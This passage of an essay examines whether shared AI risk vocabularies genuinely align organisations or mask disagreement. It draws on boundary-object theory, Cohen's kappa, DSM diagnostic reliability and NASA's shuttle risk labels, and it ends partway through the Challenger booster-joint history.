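# Whether Shared AI Risk Vocabularies Align Organisations or Hide Disagreement

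## What a shared AI risk vocabulary is for, and how to tell agreement from its appearance

A shared AI risk vocabulary is a set of named risk categories meant to be shared by several groups or organisations. Companies, regulators and researchers have adopted such lists so that engineers, executives and compliance staff (the people who show that an organisation meets laws, standards and its own policies) can talk about the same failures of AI systems. They may still use the same word for different failures. "Safety" is probably the broadest word in the vocabulary, and two American documents written less than two years apart give it meanings that barely overlap.

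The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) is a white paper with no legal force. The first of its five principles, "Safe and Effective Systems", mostly concerns everyday use. Under this principle, developers should consult the people affected, test before release, monitor afterwards and be ready to withdraw a system. The examples of unsafe technology include a model that hundreds of American hospitals installed to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent study found that the model performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore out staff with false alarms. In other examples, stalkers used a device for finding lost items to follow their victims, and delivery drivers lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off.

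The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as an event that demonstrably raised the risk of catastrophic "critical harm". One example was the theft of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. Developers would have had to guard against these harms for models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million, and for some models built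 from them. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, concluded that a model could be safe under SB 1047 and fail the Blueprint, and that a model that followed the Blueprint could still cause critical harm. The sepsis model is an example of the first case, since it was almost certainly far too small for the bill to cover, and its false alarms on a ward fell far short of half a billion dollars in damage. The second could happen if a developer thoroughly tested a large model in its intended uses, and a hostile group then stole the weights and used them to attack a power grid. This example is less clear-cut, because developers following the Blueprint should also protect people from unintended but foreseeable uses, and a strict reader could count theft among them.

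At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Safety in Context* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University said that people define and measure risk, whereas safety is a social construct, a level of risk that they have agreed to accept. This definition explains how both documents can be using the word "safety" properly. Two groups can share the definition and still disagree about which systems are safe, because each has accepted different risks on behalf of different people.

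### Taxonomies, registers and frameworks

Risk vocabularies reach organisations in several forms. A risk taxonomy arranges the vocabulary into defined categories and sub-categories for sorting risks or incidents. Academics, companies, standards bodies and governments write many of them, and the MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from dozens of earlier lists. Some taxonomies have legal force, as in the EU AI Act, which sets different duties for different categories of system. A risk register is an organisation's running list of its risks, each with a category, a rating and an owner. Risk managers usually keep the register, and departments supply the entries. A risk framework is a procedure for finding, rating and treating risks. The best known for AI is the voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023.

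Shared AI risk vocabularies serve people who want different things from a category. Suppose a hospital enters a sepsis model's false alarms in its risk register. The engineer who maintains the model wants a category that narrows down the cause. The patients may differ from those in the training data, someone may have set the alarm threshold too low, or the nurses may have changed how they record temperatures. Each cause needs a different repair, and a heading such as "unreliable output" does not separate them. An executive who must weigh the false alarms against a staff shortage and an ageing boiler wants few categories, one rating scale and the name of the person responsible. Compliance staff want to know whether the hospital must report the fault, to whom and by what date, and what record will satisfy an auditor.

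Categories fine enough for the engineer would give the executive several hundred rows to read. Nesting the categories helps, since the executive can read the top level and the engineer the bottom one. It helps compliance staff less, because the limits of a legal duty need not match either the causes of a fault or its cost. Either somebody will have to work with a category that fits their job badly, or everybody will use the same heading to mean different things without saying so.

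### The case for loose terms

It may be healthy for organisations to use the same heading for different things without saying so. The standard argument for this comes from *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989), a study of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley from 1907 to 1939. The museum's director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence that changing environments drive evolution. Its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of Californian wildlife before settlement destroyed it. Amateur collectors liked the expeditions and cared about conservation, trappers wanted money, and the university administration wanted prestige and funding. Together they still built an important research collection, and Star and Griesemer concluded that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation".

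Their explanation was the boundary object, a thing or term loose enough for different groups to use in their own ways and stable enough for all of them to recognise. California was one. The collectors' maps of the state showed campsites, trails and good places to collect. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show "life zones" from ecological theory. Both groups could say where an animal came from without agreeing on what a map of California was for.

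The museum also relied on strict methods, which people who cite it in favour of loose terms tend to leave out. Grinnell imposed exacting rules for preserving and labelling specimens and taking notes, and collectors filled in a standard form for each animal. Enforcing the rules took constant effort. Alexander complained that it was almost impossible to persuade a trapper to kill an animal without hitting it on the head, which broke the skull and ruined the specimen. Star and Griesemer give these methods as much credit as the boundary objects. The rules standardised how people collected while letting them disagree about why, so collectors could hold any view of evolution as long as they recorded the habitat and time of capture.

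Star later objected to how others had used the idea. In a 2010 essay, which appeared in French as *Ceci n'est pas un objet-frontière !*, she wrote that scholars had concentrated on interpretive flexibility, the freedom to read an object differently. They had neglected the working arrangements around the object and the movement back and forth between its loose common form and its precise local ones. In a passage from the English version, which Moore quotes in a blog post, Star observed that administrators and regulators try over time to control that movement and to make the loose and precise forms equivalent. Her observation seems to fit risk taxonomies, as when an agency takes a word like "safety" and makes it a box on a form.

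In his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, the historian of physics Peter Galison described "trading zones", where groups with different theories and habits work out local rules of exchange. For example, physicists and engineers developing radar during the Second World War both used "equivalent circuits", which the physicists expressed in field theory and the engineers saw as an extension of their radio toolkit. Over time the two groups developed something like a pidgin, a simplified contact language, which was enough to make the equipment work. Groups in a trading zone can disagree even about what the exchange means, but they need to meet often and share something that visibly works or fails. A compliance officer who reads an engineer's register entry once a quarter lacks both the regular contact and the shared test.

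Vagueness within a single organisation can be deliberate. Eisenberg, a communication scholar, argued in 1984 that clarity is a poor standard for judging organisational communication, because people at work have several goals, some of which conflict. He called the useful kind of vagueness "strategic ambiguity". It lets people with different aims support one statement, which he called "unified diversity", and it makes change easier, since members can reinterpret a loosely worded goal without abandoning it. He also listed a less attractive function: ambiguity strengthens whatever listeners already think of the speaker and preserves privileged positions. When a trusted executive promises "responsible deployment", the executive benefits because listeners supply their own definitions, but the promise is little help to an engineer with less standing who needs to know whether it rules out next month's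 launch.

Other organisation scholars see ambiguity only as an obstacle to collective action. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast this body of research with Eisenberg's tradition. They quote Mats Alvesson and Stefan Sveningsson, who called ambiguity an "ugly" aspect of organisations because nobody can tell what needs to be remedied.

The most careful defence of leaving disagreements unsettled comes from law. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observed that people in a legal dispute often agree on the outcome, and on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on any deep principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two judges may both rule against a search, one because they care about privacy and the other because they distrust the police, and neither has to persuade the other. Sunstein sees this as a source of social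 stability and a form of mutual respect.

Much of Sunstein's 1995 account does not support vague common language, although it is usually read that way. It describes people who agree about a case without settling the theory behind it, whereas people who share a word like "safety" agree on an abstraction without settling how it applies to cases. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) covers this second pattern. It distinguishes agreement on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, which helps people write a constitution, from agreement on particular doctrines and practices, which helps them live under one. An AI risk vocabulary starts as agreement on abstractions, but an engineer deciding whether to release a model needs agreement on particular practices.

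Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They suggested that researchers worried about present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, and those worried about the long-term dangers of advanced AI could both back rules against AI-generated disinformation, for partly different reasons. But they warned against careless use of the method. Unlike an agreement on a certification scheme with named safety tests, an agreement that developers should ensure responsible development may commit people to nothing, and it also discourages them from airing their differences. Stix and Maas call this a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". In their view, even a well-made agreement may fail suddenly when a new question comes up, because nobody has worked out its limits.

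Wang argues that "safety" is a boundary object and cites President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, where the word covered civil rights, job losses and biosecurity. People with very different worries could therefore support one text, which is the benefit the word's defenders describe. But Wang also writes that when American policymakers began to treat competition with China as a matter of AI safety, the possibility that the competition itself adds to the danger was overlooked. Shared words usually leave differences in meaning unstated, but Vice President Kamala Harris made one clear to everyone in the room at the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023. She described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

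### Disagreement that nobody notices

The arguments for loose terms are strongest when people know, at least roughly, that others read the term differently. Alexander, for example, knew that most trappers saw only the commercial value of a skin, and Grinnell told her that the university's president and regents would naturally measure the museum in dollars. Disagreement is hidden when groups use one term in incompatible ways and each believes the others mean the same thing by it.

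*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) uses the term "counterfeit boundary objects" for words that groups wrongly think they understand in the same way. Its examples are words that people who govern AI agents have borrowed from psychology, such as "learning", "memory" and "trust". Training changes a model's weights, so it is reasonable to say that the model learned in training. An organisation may then start saying that the deployed agent is learning from its users, although the weights no longer change. A manager who hears "learning" may widen the agent's permissions, as one would for an employee with a year's experience, while the engineer who wrote the word meant only that the agent retrieves stored notes. On this account, groups using a genuine boundary object cooperate knowing that their readings differ, whereas groups using a counterfeit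 one cooperate because they think their readings are the same. The paper also distinguishes counterfeit boundary objects from Galison's trading zones, where each group's meaning developed in its own practice, because the counterfeit terms are borrowed from another discipline and retain its assumptions.

The paper is, by its own account, a conceptual analysis rather than an empirical study. Its main evidence is a close reading of the EU AI Act. It also uses Microsoft's handling of the erratic Bing chatbot in 2023 as an illustration, without claiming that different words would have led to different engineering. The lack of empirical work matters because what its users believe makes a boundary object counterfeit, and finding out whether engineers and regulators hold that belief requires asking them or watching them work, not just reading legislation.

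The requirement that users know about differences in meaning is also an addition to the original theory. Star and Griesemer define a boundary object by its flexibility and common structure, and their definition doesn't mention awareness. At the museum, Grinnell and Alexander knew what the trappers and amateurs wanted, while many collectors had little understanding of the theory their specimens would serve. The arrangement worked because the people who designed the forms knew where the meanings differed and made sure the differences did no damage. So perhaps not everyone needs to know about them, but the people who design the categories and those who act on them probably do.

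In 1999, Davis Baird and Mark Cohen described a small but worrying case from medicine in which two professions could read the same image differently. During the development of magnetic resonance imaging, surgeons saw a lesion where an engineer familiar with the machine would have recognised an artefact of how staff were using it. It took a person trained in both physics and surgery to notice the difference and work out a procedure to correct it.

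### No common language, no common meaning, no common interest

How much a shared vocabulary can help people depends on what divides them. In articles from 2002 and 2004, the management scholar Paul Carlile, who studied product development in manufacturing firms, distinguished three obstacles.

Sometimes people have no common language. For example, an engineer's report on a sepsis model might give a "positive predictive value", a term the ward manager doesn't know. Carlile calls this a syntactic boundary. The remedy is to transfer information in agreed terms, and a glossary is enough for that.

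Sometimes two groups use the same words but mean different things, which is called a semantic boundary. An engineer and a ward manager may both say that a model "performs well". The engineer means that it ranks sick patients above healthy ones in test data, while the ward manager means that nurses act on its alarms and patients recover. A glossary entry for "performance" won't reveal the difference unless somebody thinks to ask. The two then have to translate for each other, usually by discussing a real case.

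The pragmatic boundary is harder because people understand each other but lack a common interest. Raising the alarm threshold would give the nurses fewer alarms but miss some patients. If the model were withdrawn, the vendor would lose a contract and the executive who bought it would be embarrassed. Carlile argues that people at such a boundary have knowledge and commitments at stake, and that some of them will have to give something up. He calls this process transforming knowledge, and it involves negotiation and often conflict.

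A risk taxonomy deals with the first obstacle almost by definition and can help with the second if its definitions are good. It cannot remove the third, a conflict of interest, but it can disguise it by letting people treat it as a problem of wording and keep discussing definitions. The panels in the National Academies proceedings repeatedly make this point. Aiha Nguyen of the research institute Data & Society said that power determines how much risk is acceptable and who bears it. Better definitions would have done little for the data scientists described by Melissa Valentine of Stanford, who worked closely with users, had less authority than others on their team, and therefore had to compromise on analytical practices they thought important.

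### Measuring agreement

Only part of this is open to measurement, namely whether two people put the same case in the same category. The obvious measure is the share of cases on which they agree, and it misleads, because people who sort at random will agree some of the time, and very often if most cases go under one heading. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now called Cohen's kappa:

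kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each reader uses each category. Suppose two readers sort 100 incidents into two categories, each puts 70 in the first, and they agree on 80 incidents. If they had sorted at random in those proportions, both would have chosen the first category 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and the second 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 49% + 9% = 58%, or 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

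Suppose instead that the first category is a catch-all, broad enough to include unlike cases. Each reader puts 90 incidents there, and the two agree on 84 overall. Raw agreement has gone up, but chance alone would produce 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11.

| | 70 in the first category | 90 in a catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers choose the first category | 60 | 82 |
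| Both readers choose the second category | 20 | 2 |
| The readers disagree | 20 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance agreement | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The row for the second category shows that, with the catch-all, each reader put ten incidents in that category but they agreed on only two. A company could truthfully report "84% agreement" on such a scheme even though its vocabulary hardly distinguishes anything.

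Kappa can come out low when one kind of incident is rare, even if the readers are careful, so it is best read beside the full table. It also measures agreement, not accuracy, so two analysts who apply the same mistaken rule from the same manual will score 1.

### Four questions for any shared vocabulary

The arguments for and against loose terms turn on facts about particular groups, and four questions draw those facts out.

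1. Do different groups classify the same event alike? Kappa answers this when someone has run the test, preferably with readers from different departments, since two engineers may agree with each other and with nobody else. A high score still leaves open that a vocabulary has aligned everybody on a mistaken belief, so the classifications need checking against what the system actually did.

2. Do they know where their readings differ? A low kappa does little harm if each group can predict how the others will classify a case and allows for it. Interviews and observation are the main evidence here. The simplest test is to ask an engineer what the compliance team will understand by an entry, and then to ask the compliance team.

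3. Does the category change what anyone does? Staff can fill in a register faithfully while executives make the decisions by other means, from a budget, a launch date or a conversation in a corridor. Evidence that a category matters would be a delayed release, a repair that someone paid for, or a system withdrawn because of how people had classified it.

4. What happens when a hard case forces a choice? Loose terms cost little while every group can act on its own reading. The cost appears when one reading says to ship the product and another says to stop, and the groups have to choose between them. They may have a procedure for settling it, or the person with the most authority may decide what the word meant all along.

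## Psychiatric diagnosis: one manual, different uses

The *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) is the American Psychiatric Association's list of recognised mental disorders, with a definition and a code for each. Clinicians, insurers, researchers and courts rely on it, and it is probably the best-documented case of a shared classification being used for different purposes. The first edition appeared in 1952 and the fifth, DSM-5, in 2013, but the current format dates from the third edition, published in 1980.

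Earlier editions of the manual described each disorder loosely, and psychiatrists could use the same word for very different conditions. Around 1970, researchers showed American and British psychiatrists the same filmed interviews with patients. For one patient, 85% of the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia, compared with 7% of the British. Differences in schizophrenia rates between New York and London partly reflected how psychiatrists in each city made diagnoses.

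The 1980 edition, DSM-III, replaced the prose with checklists. The current checklist for major depression requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations of symptoms, and two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Nobody has shown that five is a better threshold than four or six.

The introduction to DSM-III described the manual as "generally atheoretical" about causes. A psychoanalyst and a biological psychiatrist could therefore count the same symptoms while disagreeing about their causes, much as Grinnell's collectors could fill in his forms whatever they thought of evolution. The association also had a professional motive. According to *Diagnostic Ambivalence* (Whooley, 2010), psychiatrists faced growing competition from other professions, and a standard, medical-looking classification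 helped them secure their authority. It also reduced their independence somewhat, because outside institutions could now read the criteria and hold psychiatrists to the literal wording.

### Who needs a code

Clinicians use a diagnosis as shorthand with colleagues and as a starting point for treatment. American insurers use it to decide whether to pay, although bills use codes that the DSM prints beside its own diagnoses and that come from an adapted version of the World Health Organization's ICD. Researchers use the diagnostic criteria to decide who can join a study, and courts use them when a person's mental condition is in dispute.

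For *The DSM and Professional Practice*, Halpin (2016) interviewed 27 psychiatrists and psychologists who both treated patients and did research, and observed a neuroscience laboratory and professional meetings. He concluded that the DSM works as several taxonomies, each specific to its context.

His account of recruitment for research shows how much they can differ. Before admitting someone to a schizophrenia study, staff spent two to three hours on a structured interview covering the manual's disorders, and they accepted only people who had schizophrenia and no other disorder. Yet speakers at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting repeatedly said that the typical patient has three disorders, which would rule that patient out of the study. Healthy volunteers were also hard to find. One psychiatrist said that only 15% to 19% of his "normals" had no disorder, and that his colleagues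 called these people "supernormal".

DSM-5 contains a warning that it was not written to answer the questions courts ask. *Is justice served by reliance on ICD and DSM classifications* (Rix, 2026) describes an English case from 2005 about whether doctors could treat a detained man, Mr B, without his consent. An expert instructed by Mr B's solicitors argued that they could not, because he had never met the criteria for mania or hypomania, which set minimum durations of seven and four days. The court accepted that four days was an arbitrary minimum and did not let the criteria decide the legal question. In a Scottish case from 2022, a former priest sought damages for sexual abuse at school, and the court found that he had suffered a psychiatric injury although his condition did not fall within DSM-5. In both cases the judges treated the clinical category as evidence and decided the legal question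 themselves.

### Working around the manual

Insurers and hospital managers do not always allow clinicians that freedom. Whooley conducted in-depth interviews about how the DSM is used with psychiatrists who, according to Halpin, were in private practice. They were ambivalent about the manual. It gave their profession legitimacy, but they wanted to use their own judgement and had developed what Whooley calls "workarounds" to keep some room for it.

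Some psychiatrists thought about patients using typologies other than the manual's. Some fudged the codes on official paperwork, which, according to Halpin's summary, ensured that patients received their insurance benefits. Some negotiated the diagnosis with the patient, so the recorded category partly reflected what the patient would accept. In any of these cases, a reader who took the code as a report of what the psychiatrist had found could be wrong.

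The reader could not easily correct for the error either, because clinicians both overstate and understate problems when they diagnose. Probst interviewed thirty clinical social workers, who described a "tightrope" between making a problem sound worse to obtain services and making it sound milder to spare the client stigma. A mild code may therefore mean that the problem is mild or that the social worker was protecting the client.

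Such departures may be common even for schizophrenia, which experts regard as a stable and clear diagnosis. In *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis*, over half of the clinicians surveyed said they had assigned the diagnosis when a patient did not meet the DSM criteria, and about 10% said this happened frequently. Nearly half also reported disagreements over patients who did meet the criteria. These are recollections rather than audited cases, but most respondents were experienced, and many wrote psychiatric opinions for legal proceedings.

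Halpin partly disagrees with Whooley. He interviewed clinicians from hospitals and clinics and found that they worked within the manual. They knew the criteria well enough to recite them when he tested them on randomly chosen disorders. They used the DSM for a first "snapshot" of a patient and then built up a more precise picture than the manual requires.

Halpin's findings on billing make the disagreement look smaller. A psychologist who could bill Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, under either physical-health or mental-health codes said that her employer strongly encouraged the mental-health codes because they paid more, perhaps $30 more a session. A psychiatrist admitted that she often had to give healthy patients a diagnosis because the insurer would not otherwise cover the visit. In both Halpin's and Whooley's settings, the code did more than record a clinical finding.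 Whooley's psychiatrists adjusted codes to protect their patients and their own judgement, whereas employers in Halpin's hospitals pressed for codes that brought in more revenue.

Managers could also decide what a category meant. Another psychiatrist in Halpin's study had trained at a residential centre in a high-crime area, where many children met the criteria for conduct disorder because they were involved with gangs. She thought their behaviour came from their surroundings, and that anxiety was the better diagnosis if they needed one at all. She also thought a diagnosis of conduct disorder could expose them to the criminal justice system later. Her supervisors read the criteria literally and told her to diagnose conduct disorder.

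### One patient, two records

A psychologist told Halpin about a 17-year-old who initially met the criteria for borderline personality disorder, a lasting pattern of unstable moods and relationships. The patient was also severely anxious and had a history of abuse. During therapy, the psychologist began to suspect reactive attachment disorder, which clinicians link to severe neglect or disrupted care in early childhood. He checked the DSM, found that the patient also met those criteria, added the diagnosis to his report and changed the direction of treatment. He left the insurance form as it was because the insurer did not require a formal change.

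Halpin does not follow the paperwork further, but we can infer how different readers would take it. A colleague who takes over the case would learn from the psychologist's notes that the patient's early life is central to treatment. The insurer's clerk would see a borderline diagnosis that still justifies the sessions, which is all the clerk needs. A researcher who counts disorders from insurance claims would record one case of borderline personality disorder and none of reactive attachment disorder, and could not know that the psychologist had changed his mind. A lawyer who obtained both documents might present the mismatch as incompetence or dishonesty, although neither document is false.

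The psychologist knows exactly where his two records differ, and the clerk has little reason to care. The researcher, who is furthest from the clinic and never speaks to either of them, is the most likely to make a mistake.

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel was once in that researcher's position. He and his colleagues tried to learn from the files of the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, how it chose which applicants to treat. The files nearly always gave a patient's sex and usually the age, but only about a third gave occupation, religion or education. In *"Good" Organizational Reasons for "Bad" Clinic Records* (1967), Garfinkel argued that carelessness did not explain the gaps.

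Staff left forms incomplete partly because recording facts that somebody might want one day took time away from patients. The possibility that others might use the records to judge them also encouraged staff to write guardedly. Garfinkel's main point was about the purpose of the files. His team had tried to read them as an actuarial record, from which a stranger could count and compare cases. The staff kept them more like the papers behind a contract, so that they could show, if challenged, that clinic and patient had dealt with each other properly. Colleagues who knew the patient and the clinic's habits could fill in what a brief entry left out, but Garfinkel's coders could not. A longer form would not have helped much, because the staff would have had the same reasons for leaving it half empty.

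The teenager's insurance form is a "bad" record in Garfinkel's sense. A researcher can learn little from it, but it does everything the psychologist and the insurer need. Nurses divide their paperwork in a similar way. Ngin's *Recordkeeping Practices of Nurses in Hospitals* found that most of their administrative records enter the patient's official file and most of their clinical notes do not, although the nurses find the notes more useful.

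### The DSM-5 field trials

Workarounds are deliberate, so they don't show whether clinicians would agree if they tried to apply the criteria faithfully. The American Psychiatric Association ran trials to test this before it published DSM-5. Greco, in *What is the DSM*, counts DSM-5 among the editions that made only incremental changes to the 1980 model, so the trials also tested the checklist approach after three decades of use.

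*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (Clarke et al., 2013) reports that 279 clinicians assessed 2,246 patients at eleven sites. A different clinician interviewed over 86% of the patients again, between four hours and two weeks later. The organisers chose this interval to keep the two assessments independent while limiting the number of patients who would fall ill or recover in between. Neither clinician knew of any earlier diagnosis. Each conducted their usual interview, then completed a computerised checklist. The clinicians received only the kind of training that would be available to any clinician after the manual was published. The trials included patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical picture, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

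*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives the results as a version of kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. These are the figures for adults with three common diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Sites | Kappa | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
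| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |

For this version of kappa, the chance that a second clinician will confirm a diagnosis is kappa + P × (1 − kappa), where P is the share of patients who have the diagnosis. At the Houston site, kappa for depression was 0.25 and P was 0.36, so the second clinician would confirm a diagnosis of depression about 52% of the time. If the first clinician had not diagnosed depression, the second still would in about 27% of cases. For PTSD at the same site, the figures are 82% and 13%.

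The trial team attributed much of the difference to overlapping disorders. Suppose one clinician in Houston diagnoses a patient with depression, anxiety, alcohol use disorder and PTSD, while another decides that PTSD accounts for all the symptoms. They agree about PTSD but disagree about the other three diagnoses, even if the patient told them both the same story. DSM-III had rules that let a more severe disorder override a lesser one in such cases, but later editions dropped many of them. This scenario fits the Houston figures well, though the team did not show how often it happened.

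David Kupfer, who chaired the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that symptoms of depression and anxiety can also fluctuate over several weeks. The trials allowed at most two weeks between assessments so that patients would not change much. Fluctuation could still explain some of the disagreement, because a patient with exactly five symptoms loses the diagnosis when one of them lifts. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* (2013), an editorial published with the results, attributed more of the disagreement to the category itself. The criteria for major depression, which the association had left unchanged, cover gravely disabled patients as well as many people who never seek treatment.

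The patients may have given the two clinicians different answers, so the trials alone cannot show that the clinicians meant different things by "depression". The trials do show that agreement depends on more than the wording of the criteria. Every site used the same criteria, but kappa for borderline personality disorder was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston, and for bipolar I disorder it was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

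High agreement can also mislead. A diagnosis of conduct disorder requires only three of fifteen listed behaviours, so two clinicians could agree on the diagnosis without noticing any of the same behaviours. Rix warns expert witnesses about this because a court may mistake agreement on a label for agreement on the facts behind it.

### Are other doctors any better?

Before the results came out, members of the trial team argued for judging psychiatry by the standards of the rest of medicine. They considered a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 a realistic goal and one between 0.2 and 0.4 acceptable. They pointed out that agreement is often modest when two doctors separately examine the same patient. Studies had found kappas of 0.36 to 0.60 for diagnosing anaemia from the lining of the eyelid, 0.39 to 0.43 for skin and soft-tissue infections, and 0.07 to 0.26 for pelvic examination findings.

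By that standard, agreement on PTSD is very good. Agreement on major depression is below the ranges for anaemia and skin infections and just above the range for pelvic examinations, so the comparison is only a weak defence of that diagnosis. The three studies are also little basis for a standard, and the researchers who studied skin infections themselves called their agreement "poor". A commentary in Psychiatric Times objected that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would return the profession to the time before DSM-III.

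Two researchers who had run the DSM-III field trial added that clinicians in that trial had reached an overall kappa of 0.66 with separate interviews. This point is weaker than it looks. *Part II* explains that many diagnoses in the earlier trial had fewer than six patients, and that the researchers merged them into broad classes such as anxiety disorders. Two clinicians who disagreed about which anxiety disorder a patient had would still have agreed on the class. The old rules for when one disorder overrode another also removed much of the overlap that caused problems in the later trial.

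The comparison with medicine has a more basic weakness. A doctor who suspects anaemia from a pale eyelid can usually settle the question with a blood test, but a psychiatrist who is unsure about depression can mostly only talk to the patient again. Talking again does help, as the editorial noted, since clinicians normally revise a diagnosis over many visits. The trials allowed only one interview each and did not measure how much further interviews help.

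### What the manual made possible

Clinicians, insurers and researchers still find the DSM very useful. A hospital can bill for treating depression, and an insurer can pay, without either having a view on what depression is. Agreement has also improved on schizophrenia, the diagnosis that once divided American and British psychiatrists. It was modest in the DSM-5 trials, with a kappa of 0.46, but according to the editorial, the old confusion between schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder had largely gone.

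Common criteria also let researchers pool their statistics, and they soon found a fault in the criteria. After DSM-III came out, a large American survey, the Epidemiologic Catchment Area study, found that people very often met the criteria for several disorders at once. The rules that let one disorder override another had obscured this overlap, so later editions removed many of them. Researchers could not have established this overlap from the loose descriptions, because interviewers in different cities would have been counting different things.

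Researchers who don't believe in the categories still use them to recruit people for studies. A psychiatrist who studied schizophrenia told Halpin that it "simply doesn't exist" as a single disease and compared it to a cough, which can come from bronchitis or a lung tumour. He kept using the DSM definition in his own studies, which at least let other researchers know what kind of patient he had recruited.

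The drawback is that a study may mix several illnesses under one name. Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, said that most drugs work for only half of a study's participants because the groups are so varied. In 2013 he announced a rival research scheme based on functions of the brain and behaviour, such as arousal. The laboratory that Halpin observed applied for funding tied to the scheme. Its researchers kept their DSM interview and added a group of people whose depression was too mild to meet the DSM criteria.

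## "Acceptable risk" at NASA before Challenger and Columbia

Engineers and managers at NASA, the American space agency, used their risk labels mainly to decide whether a space shuttle could fly, and most of the labels had written definitions. NASA still lost two shuttles, each with a crew of seven, to faults that its reviews had accepted. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch.

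After both accidents, official inquiries took testimony and published internal documents, so readers can compare the labels people wrote down with what they believed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by William Rogers and known as the Rogers Commission, reported in June 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its *Report Volume I* in 2003.

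### NASA's risk labels

The two inquiries explain the main labels as follows. NASA introduced "in-family" only after Challenger.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | Failure of the component could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew |
| Criticality 1R | The component has a backup ("R" for redundant), and failure of both could destroy the shuttle or kill the crew |
| Waiver | Formal permission to fly despite an unmet requirement |
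| In-flight anomaly | A problem that a named NASA organisation must resolve, or prove harmless, before the next launch |
| In-family | A problem that NASA has met before, analysed and understood |
| Out-of-family | Performance outside the expected range, or new to NASA |
| Accepted risk | A threat that NASA understands, cannot completely eliminate, thinks unlikely to recur and considers tolerable |
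| No safety-of-flight issue | A circumstance that NASA understands and that poses no threat to crew or vehicle |

Analysts had to assume the worst conditions when they assigned a criticality, so a component did not get the R if its backup would work on most flights but might fail on a bad one. The shuttle's design rules also required most systems to survive a single failure. A Criticality 1 component did not meet them and needed a waiver.

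Before each launch, NASA and its contractors considered open problems in a chain of flight readiness reviews. Contractors first certified their hardware at Level IV. The reviews then moved up to project managers at NASA's centres (Level III), the shuttle programme manager in Houston (Level II) and headquarters (Level I).

### The booster joint

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. The second ring was a backup in case the first failed.

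In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joints opened slightly, although its engineers had calculated that they would close. The movement could lift the second ring off the surface it was supposed to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The second called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". The commission found no reply to it, and Thiokol's engineers continued to doubt the measurements.

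NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R in November 1980. According to the same entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal if the first failed after motor pressure had passed about 40% of its maximum. When the commission showed this text to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager when Challenger flew, he said he would call the joint Criticality 1.

After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the second ring, and on 17 December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. Headquarters approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and a colleague said NASA had approved it so that the flight could go ahead, but Michael Weeks, the official who signed it, denied any connection. Weeks remembered the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the programme.

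The new label was correct, but many of the people responsible for the joint still believed it had a backup. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with one reliable seal, told investigators, "I thought it was already 1R." Three Marshall managers thought the second ring would work unless the parts fit together unusually badly. Glynn Lunney, the programme manager at the time of the waiver, thought so too.

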